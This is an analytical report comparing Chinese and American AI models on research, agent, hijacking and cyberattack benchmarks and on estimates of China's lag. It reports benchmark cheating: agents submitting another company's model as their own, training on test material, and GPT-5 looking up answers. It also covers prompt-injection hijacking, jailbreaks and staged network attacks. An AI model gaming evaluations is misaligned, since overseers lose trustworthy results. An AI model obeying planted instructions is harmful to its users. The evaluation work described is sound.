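Test conditions differed between models. METR ran the DeepSeek models in the AIDE scaffold, which had done better in early trials than Triframe, the scaffold used for the timed tasks. R1 did the main work and V3 gave it feedback, because feedback was an easier job and R1 was slow. The Claude models used a different scaffold, and o1 worked in two-hour stretches when given two hours or more. METR also did less elicitation than for its other tasks because it had no separate practice problems for AI research.

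The time limit made scores depend on how fast the hosting company ran the model. METR doesn't think R1's slow reasoning explains its low score, because R1 split its time between thinking and running commands much as other models did.

Some of V3's errors were especially harmful in this kind of work. It often made mistakes in simple arithmetic, such as comparing two decimal numbers, so it misread the log of its own scores. An agent that cannot tell whether its last change helped has little chance of improving a program step by step. V3 also repeated the same failed action many times.

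### Newer models on AutoLab

METR has published no report on the Chinese models of 2026, and government evaluators have focused on other abilities, especially cyberattack. Evidence about the newer Chinese models' ability to do AI research comes mainly from academic benchmarks, which include only a few runs of each model and no scores from timed human experts. The models' research ability has therefore been tested much less thoroughly than their cyberattack ability.

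*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these benchmarks to RE-Bench. It has 36 tasks, each with a working but inefficient starting program and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Seven concern model development, such as selecting training data or running reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The starting program scores 0, and a human-written solution scores 0.5 or 1 depending on the type of task. All the models used the same scaffold and attempted each task three times.

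| Model | All tasks, average | Model development, average | Model development, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| GLM-5 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead, but the Chinese models did about as well at model development as the other American ones, or slightly better. Small differences mean little with seven tasks and three attempts. The older Kimi K2.5, for example, averaged 0.46 on model development, above its successor K2.6. Repeated attempts also narrowed the gap with Opus 4.6, as Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 0.39 to 0.61, nearly Opus's average, when only its best attempt counted.

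The best predictor of a high score was whether an agent kept measuring and revising its work, rather than the quality of its first solution. Xu and colleagues found that some models stopped early and others used up their time without producing a valid answer. They include GPT-5.4 among the models whose failures had little to do with coding ability. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese models that outscored it are better at research.

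### Training small models without help

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower test. It covers post-training, the stage that turns a model trained only to predict text into a useful assistant. An agent receives a small model that hasn't been post-trained, one benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single high-end graphics chip, but no starter code or training data. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and another language model checks for cheating. Four small models are each paired with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

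The untrained models average 7.5%, and their developers' post-trained versions average 51.1%. The table gives results from the original March 2026 paper and later public results that *TrainExplorer* (2026) reprints. Claude Code is a scaffold from Anthropic, Codex is one from OpenAI, and OpenCode is an open-source one that works with many models.

| Model | Scaffold | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
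| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.2% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenCode | 17.3% | Rank and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | OpenCode | 13.9% | Rank and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode | 10.3% | Rank and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenCode | 7.7% | Rank and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | OpenCode | 7.2% | Rank and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 36.2% | *TrainExplorer* |
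| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 32.9% | *TrainExplorer* |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 32.0% | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 31.7% | *TrainExplorer* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 28.6% | *TrainExplorer* |

In March the Chinese models achieved little. The models that GLM-5 and the two Kimi models trained averaged well below 18.1%, the score the untrained models reached when shown a few worked examples. But Rank and colleagues ran these agents only once, and the scaffold may have held them back. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in OpenCode, though Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Claude Code.

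By November the difference was much smaller. In the same scaffold, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were about one point behind Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of Opus 4.7. A one-point difference is negligible, because in the March results, agents run three times typically varied by one to four points between runs.

Kimi K3's total also depends heavily on one benchmark. Kimi K3 led all the general-purpose agents in the comparison on four of the seven benchmarks, but scored only 9.7% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.4%. BFCL has a weight of about 7.5% in the total. If Kimi K3 had matched GPT-5.6 Sol on BFCL, it would have scored about 38% overall and come first.

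*TrainExplorer*, by researchers at Chinese universities and Alibaba, describes a scaffold that raised GLM-5.2's score from 31.7% to 39.0% without changing its weights. The scaffold first selects training methods from a library of more than 300 papers. It then changes one part of the process at a time, so that the agent can tell which change helped. GLM-5.2 switched to a different training objective or data source between 37.5% of pairs of consecutive runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. GLM-5.2's 39.0% is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but the researchers did not test GPT-5.6 Sol in the new scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is the better researcher.

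Some agents cheated in PostTrainBench. Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished Alibaba model as its own work after its attempts at training failed, and it also trained on material copied from the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. Flagged runs receive the untrained model's score, so detected cheating lowers an agent's total, but the checker can miss violations. METR saw no cheating by V3 or R1 when it briefly reviewed their RE-Bench runs by hand.

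The agents trained models with at most 4 billion parameters, for one benchmark at a time. Improving a leading general-purpose model is harder, because it takes far more computing power and the model has to work across many subjects at once.

### Designing the tests themselves

RE-Bench, AutoLab and PostTrainBench all give the agent a way to score its work. Researchers in a new area often have to devise their own, and *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this. Each agent had three hours and $200 to build a cheap set of at least 100 questions that would rank AI models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks. The researchers then ran the sets on 13 models, including nine that the agents had not been able to test.

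Kimi K3's questions put 74.6% of pairs of models in the right order, close to the best result, 74.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 69.5%. A simple random sample of public questions, with quotas set by people, needs no agent and got 68.3%, though that figure covers one fewer model. GLM-5.3 (64.7%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (63.5%) did worse than the random sample, as did Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

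On a stricter measure, which also requires the questions to reproduce the models' actual scores, Kimi K3 fell to fifth, behind four American models. Zhang and colleagues had each agent design only one set of questions, so a second attempt could change the ranking.

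## The US government's benchmark comparisons and the estimated lag

CAISI tested some of the 2026 models that have no time horizon from METR. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published general evaluations of six Chinese models, running each on a set of benchmarks alongside American models. In 2026 it also began combining the scores into a single scale, which it uses to estimate by how many months China trails the United States. NIST now calls CAISI the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but CAISI published these evaluations under its old name.

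The size of the lag matters for policy. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. Qian describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and none of them had a clear answer.

### DeepSeek against GPT-5 and Opus 4

In its first evaluation, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Like the DeepSeek models, gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

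Several of the benchmarks only require an answer. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and SMT 2025 and OTIS-AIME 2025 have hard high-school math problems. Three others require the model to act as an agent. In SWE-Bench Verified, it must fix reported problems in real software projects. In Cybench, it solves hacking puzzles by finding a hidden string of text called a flag, and in CVE-Bench, it attacks known flaws in web applications. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, as CAISI reported in December 2025 when it added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

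| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (agent) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Cybench (agent) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (agent) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
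| GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, scored about as well as its American rivals on tests of knowledge. It was within about a point of the top score on MMLU-Pro and slightly ahead of Opus 4 on GPQA. It did worse on tasks that required it to take actions, trailing Opus 4 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5 by more than 33 on Cybench, and both by about 30 on CVE-Bench.

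CAISI summarised this as the best American model solving "over 20% more tasks" in software and cyber, while the security news site iHLS put the difference at up to 80%. Both figures are relative differences. Opus 4's 66.7% on SWE-Bench Verified is 22% higher than V3.1's 54.8%, and GPT-5's score on Cybench is 84% higher than V3.1's.

The DeepSeek models had also improved much faster as agents than in knowledge. From R1 to V3.1, the score on SWE-Bench Verified more than doubled, while the score on MMLU-Pro rose by 1.5 points. This fits METR's suspicion that DeepSeek had done little to train R1 as an agent and that even basic training would help. But most of the SWE-Bench gain came with R1-0528, and METR found that model's time horizon to be only about five minutes longer than R1's. METR's margins of error were wide and its tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but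 they show how much a model's apparent progress can depend on the test.

GPT-5's lead on Cybench needs a small correction. When CAISI searched the records of agents' runs for unintended solutions, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the answer to a Cybench task online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so even if GPT-5 had attempted each only once, the three cases would account for at most 7.5 percentage points of its lead.

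The choice of American model makes a larger difference. On Cybench, V3.1 was only 7 points behind Opus 4. It was 12 points ahead of gpt-oss on SWE-Bench Verified and about 10 behind it on Cybench. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's summary, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", fairly describes GPT-5's lead in hacking tasks, but not the results on the knowledge tests or the comparison with gpt-oss, the open-weight model an American company would most likely have used in place of DeepSeek.

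### From Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.2

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, about 1 point higher on SWE-Bench Verified and no higher on Cybench. It slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test but trailed both GPT-5 and Opus 4 on all three agent benchmarks.

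For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, CAISI published scores on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. The public has no access to the test problems of two others:

- PortBench, which CAISI built itself, gives an agent a working command-line program and asks it to rewrite the program in a different programming language. A set of hidden tests then checks whether the new version behaves like the old one, and the score is the percentage of tests it passes.
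- ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures abstract reasoning. CAISI used a "semi-private" set of tasks, meaning that a few outside parties may have seen them.

Two months later, CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on most of the same benchmarks. The table combines both sets of results as percentages rounded to whole numbers.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
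|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (agent) | 32 (partly estimated) | 39 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (agent) | 44 | 42 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (agent) | 74 | 75 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | not reported | not reported | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
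| SMT 2025 | 96 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

V4 Pro came within six points of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model in the comparison, on every science and mathematics test. It trailed by 33 points or more on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, that it performed about as well as GPT-5, and that it was therefore about eight months behind. The South Korean site Digital Today reports that V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about three times as high.

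DeepSeek's models had also become cheaper to use than their American equivalents. In 2025, CAISI had found that one American model, which iHLS identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

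These figures compare the full cost of solving a task, counting only tasks that both models solved, so they depend on how many tokens a model uses and on its prices. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens), but only about a fifth as much for input recently processed and stored on its servers. That pricing suits agents, because a scaffold typically resends the record of the model's earlier steps with each new step.

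GLM-5.2 followed in June 2026. CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. This lag of about six months is CAISI's latest overall estimate, because its later tests of Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) and GLM-5.3 covered only cyber capabilities.

### How CAISI puts models on one scale

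To say that one model is eight months behind another, CAISI first reduces a dozen or more benchmark scores to a single number. It uses a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

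Each model *i* has an ability θ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δ. The CAISI evaluation of V4 Pro gives the probability that the model solves the task as:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

The function σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses. A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ solves it half the time. METR measures difficulty by how long people take to complete a task, whereas CAISI infers it from which models succeed. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. CAISI's scale can therefore rank models, but its scores don't correspond to any amount of human work.

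CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones missing from the table above. If two models share no benchmark, the scale can still connect them through other models that took both sets of tests.

CAISI then converts θ into points like those of the Elo system for ranking chess players. According to CAISI, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10, so 200 points multiply them by about 3. For two models whose scores differ by *D* points, the ratio of their odds is:

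$$\text{odds ratio} = 10^{D/400}$$

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^1.15, or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would nearly always succeed, but the difference in success rates would be less than 5 points. Two models can therefore perform almost equally on a mathematics test and still be far apart on the scale.

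The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task, not to a benchmark's average score. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5's 71% and V4 Pro's 32% correspond to odds of about 2.4 and 0.47, a ratio of about 5. The ratio is smaller for averages because benchmarks include some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that both nearly always fail.

The formula also assumes that a model has one level of ability for everything. V4 Pro is strong at mathematics and much weaker at hacking, so its single score of 800 doesn't accurately describe its ability at either. CAISI says it chose this form of IRT, the simplest, because it is easy to work with and predicts results well.

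How much each field counts therefore matters. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each field equally. Cyber and software engineering, the two fields that test agents, make up 40% of the total. Abstract reasoning makes up 20%, and its only benchmark in the published results is ARC-AGI-2. Someone who cared only about autonomy would choose different weights, though this wouldn't necessarily make the lag longer. When CAISI fitted a scale to cyber results alone, the American model closest to GLM-5.2 was two months newer than GLM-5.2's closest match overall.

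To express the score gap in months, CAISI looks for an earlier American model with about the same score. The closest match for V4 Pro is GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also draws a straight line through the scores of each country's record-setting models. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

### Testing the eight-month figure

Random error in the scores barely affects the estimated lag. CAISI puts the margin of error on V4 Pro's score at 28 points either way. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5 and scored 999, about 200 points above the level CAISI assigns to GPT-5 and V4 Pro. At that pace, 28 points is less than a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks can change the estimate by much more.

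PortBench is one benchmark that contributes to the gap. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on PortBench, which no developer can have trained on. This could mean that V4 Pro's public score is inflated, either because its training data contained the answers or because DeepSeek trained it on similar problems. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with CAISI, argues for secret tests in general because models overfit to tests that circulate widely.

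But GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same scores as V4 Pro, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. If the gap between the two benchmarks proved contamination, it would prove it for OpenAI's small model too. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones, while SWE-Bench Verified no longer does. In that case, PortBench is the more informative test, but its results aren't evidence that DeepSeek's scores are inflated. Outsiders can't settle the question because only CAISI can run PortBench. In May 2026, CAISI promised to publish a detailed description of the benchmark.

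The match with GPT-5 also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Four benchmarks appear both in CAISI's December 2025 table, which includes GPT-5, and in its results for V4 Pro. V4 Pro scores higher on all four: 74% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA, 96% against 92% on SMT 2025, and 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME 2025. CAISI may have changed its setup in the meantime, which could explain some of the difference. Still, if the two models are equal overall, GPT-5 must have done better on some of the remaining benchmarks. CAISI's table of results for V4 Pro doesn't show which ones, because it has no column for GPT-5.

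One of those remaining benchmarks is CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro's score is partly an estimate. CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges and used IRT to predict V4 Pro's success on the rest from its estimated ability and each challenge's difficulty. This is a reasonable way to save money, but the predictions add no new evidence about the model. CAISI doesn't say how many challenges it ran or give a margin of error for the score, even though this is the only cyber benchmark in the table.

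The estimated lag can differ by months between models with similar scores. GLM-5.2 scored within about 2 points of V4 Pro on every benchmark used for both except the hacking challenges, where it was 7 points ahead of V4 Pro's estimated score. On PortBench it was 2 points behind. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December, and the estimated lag fell from eight months to six. This may be partly because CAISI had changed the mix of tests. It dropped abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing that was not used for V4 Pro. The shorter lag is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers were catching up.

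Whether the gap looks stable or growing also depends on whether it is measured in points or months. V4 Pro was about 200 points behind Opus 4.6 but 460 behind the newer GPT-5.5. An unusually strong American release immediately widens the gap in points, but the lag in months stays the same because the earlier American model that matches V4 Pro hasn't changed.

Some critics suspect CAISI of political motives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The language around the first evaluation encourages this suspicion. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted Lutnick's phrase "adversary AI", which also appears in CAISI's list of its duties.

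In response to the charge that it selected unfavourable tests, CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. If so, it can't have dropped tests because V4 Pro did well on them. The published table includes five science and mathematics tests on which V4 Pro nearly equalled the leaders, and an agency trying to embarrass DeepSeek would have had reason to leave these out. But an advance commitment doesn't show that the suite was balanced or that equal weights were the right choice, and it doesn't settle whether the suite should change between one Chinese model and the next.

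### What other trackers found

Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models on its own mix of benchmarks, showed a roughly constant gap between US and Chinese models at the time of the V4 Pro evaluation. The Decoder contrasted this with the widening gap on CAISI's chart. Both results can be right, since they use different benchmarks and scales.

The smallest estimate comes from Bloomberg Intelligence. In October 2026, it found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. LiveBench consists of questions, puzzles and short tasks. Chinese models had come close to American ones on this kind of test a year before, and it is poor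 evidence about long agent tasks. The 3% gap also can't be converted into months of lag without knowing how fast scores on the test have been rising.

Most estimates of the lag are between three and nine months. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. According to Qian, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks much as CAISI's scale does, consistently shows that China is not close to catching up.

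By late November the American lead seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had just revised the index, and the Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added. The article's nine-month figure is a forecast of what might happen if Chinese companies lose access to rented American chips and can no longer train on the outputs of American models (distillation). The article also describes Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in "intelligence", but the estimate covers only cyber capabilities.

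CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is toward the high end of the published range, but not far from the estimates of non-government groups. None of these trackers measures autonomous work separately, and the Chinese lag tends to look smaller the more a test consists of answering questions.

### Agents that follow planted instructions

CAISI also tested the models for agent hijacking, in which planted instructions turn an agent against its user. In an early experiment with such tests, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings, including an office workspace and a bank, and gives the agent tools in each. The agent encounters the attacker's instructions while doing an ordinary task. CAISI first tried AgentDojo on an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

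In the September 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on leading American models. CAISI reports that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details, all in simulation. The absolute rates were high too, which matters because a ratio can exaggerate a difference when the lower rate is close to zero. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

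GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tested it on HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and fails if it carries out any part of an attacker's task. CAISI started with 31 publicly available attacks and four malicious tasks, each hidden in turn in an email, a calendar event and a document. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, it used one set of scenarios to find the most effective attack, as a real attacker might, then measured how often that attack worked on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

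Public attacks are a weak test, though, because developers can train their models to resist them. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks and tested them on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs per model. CAISI also deliberately left the American companies' filters on, as they are for the public, but ran GLM-5.2 with no added protection, as someone hosting it privately might. The filters may therefore account for some of the American models' advantage.

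Determined people can find attacks that a fixed list misses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Some models were far more resistant than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. An attack that gets past a well-defended closed model may therefore also work on an open-weight one. GLM-5.2's perfect score against public attacks improves on DeepSeek's results, but it doesn't mean the model can safely handle untrusted email.

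GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to misuse through prompts than the DeepSeek models of 2025. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal training), compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreak usually made its answers less detailed. But it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. Its refusals in the cyber tests also seemed to depend on how obvious the purpose of a request was. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks to work through as an agent, with up to 300 messages for each.

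## Exploit writing and simulated network attacks

In 2026, outside evaluators tested Chinese open-weight models mainly on hacking. Two closed American models from April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, prompted this focus. UK AISI says they made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, and that international warnings followed. Defenders then needed to know how soon a model that anyone can download would have similar capabilities.

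Cyber tests are also useful evidence about autonomy because a program can check whether an exploit works or an agent has reached the protected data, and because a complete network attack takes dozens of steps that depend on one another. There are no METR time horizons for the Chinese models of 2026, so simulated attacks are the best available measure of how well these models sustain a long task, though they cover only one kind of work.

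UK AISI tests hacking skill and persistence separately. Each of its short tasks calls for a particular skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. Its cyber ranges require an agent to combine many skills in the right order, keep track of what it has found and recover from its mistakes.

### Seventy short tasks

UK AISI used 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty in its July 2026 study. A technically minded person with little security experience could usually solve 18. Another 25 suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 suit someone with three to ten, and 8 suit experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, and UK AISI compared the average success rates.

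At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest cyber models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

Easy tasks count heavily in the average because 43 of the 70 tasks are in the two lower levels, and strong models may solve these too often for the results to distinguish them. The expert level has too few tasks to distinguish models that are close together. But UK AISI also ran its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the closest matches stayed the same. The evidence that the lag has shrunk is weaker, because it comes from two models from 2026 and from 2025 results that outsiders can't inspect.

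CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, using different tests. It measured this on a cyber-only scale, which it builds the same way as its overall scale. The four-month estimate of this model's lag is therefore better supported than most such estimates.

The measured lag is also backward-looking. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. UK AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the later jumps in capability. If open-weight models had stayed at February's level, the measured lag would have grown by a month every month.

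### "The Last Ones"

The 32 steps of UK AISI's simulated corporate attack are checkpoints in a largely fixed order. According to TechInformed, they begin with scouting the network and attacking a web application, continue with stealing credentials and moving between machines, and end with removing data. The later checkpoints need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so an agent that has passed half of the 32 has probably done less than half of the work.

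UK AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and averaged the number of steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the cyber frontier. Results on UK AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. The leading closed models had gone much further by then. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes UK AISI's chart of the runs, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the range. With a smaller budget of 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps, while GPT-4o, a model from a year and a half earlier,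 had averaged only 1.7, according to an issue of Clark's newsletter that the site 4o4-ai reposted.

The Chinese models were cheaper to run. UK AISI estimates that a full run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 70 V4 Pro runs, but extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the point where it usually stops. The estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so the actual cost of computing may differ.

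GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the range. UK AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, takes the difference as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than proprietary ones. The difference may also arise because developers can more easily train a model on short puzzles of a familiar type than on long attacks. Either explanation would fit CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek's models were close to American ones on exam questions but well behind them as agents.

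### Writing exploits for a browser engine

*ExploitBench* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon benchmark, measures how far an agent can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 real post-2023 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. The agent receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself.

A grading program checks for up to 16 achievements, called flags. The easiest include reaching the faulty code and making the engine crash. Harder ones involve reading and changing the engine's memory at will. The hardest is arbitrary code execution, making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses. CAISI's score is the percentage of available flags that a model captures.

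Partial credit helps separate weak models from one another, but it can hide whether a model reached the most important threshold. A model could collect a third of the flags without ever writing an exploit that takes control of a machine. The Carnegie Mellon researchers therefore also looked at where each agent got stuck. They ranked exploits in tiers from 4 (least powerful) to 1 (most powerful) and counted the best of three attempts at each flaw.

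In results from May 2026, the then-current GLM and Kimi models stalled between tiers 4 and 3, as did Anthropic's small Haiku model. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini stalled between tiers 3 and 2. Only Mythos Preview regularly got further, moving from tier 2 to tier 1 on roughly 18 of 21 flaws.

CAISI's scores from early July put the models in a similar order. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

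### Kimi K3 completes the range once

Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the average of the most cyber-capable American models. The American average on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a South China Morning Post article. The Decoder reports GLM-5.2's result for arbitrary code execution.

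| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

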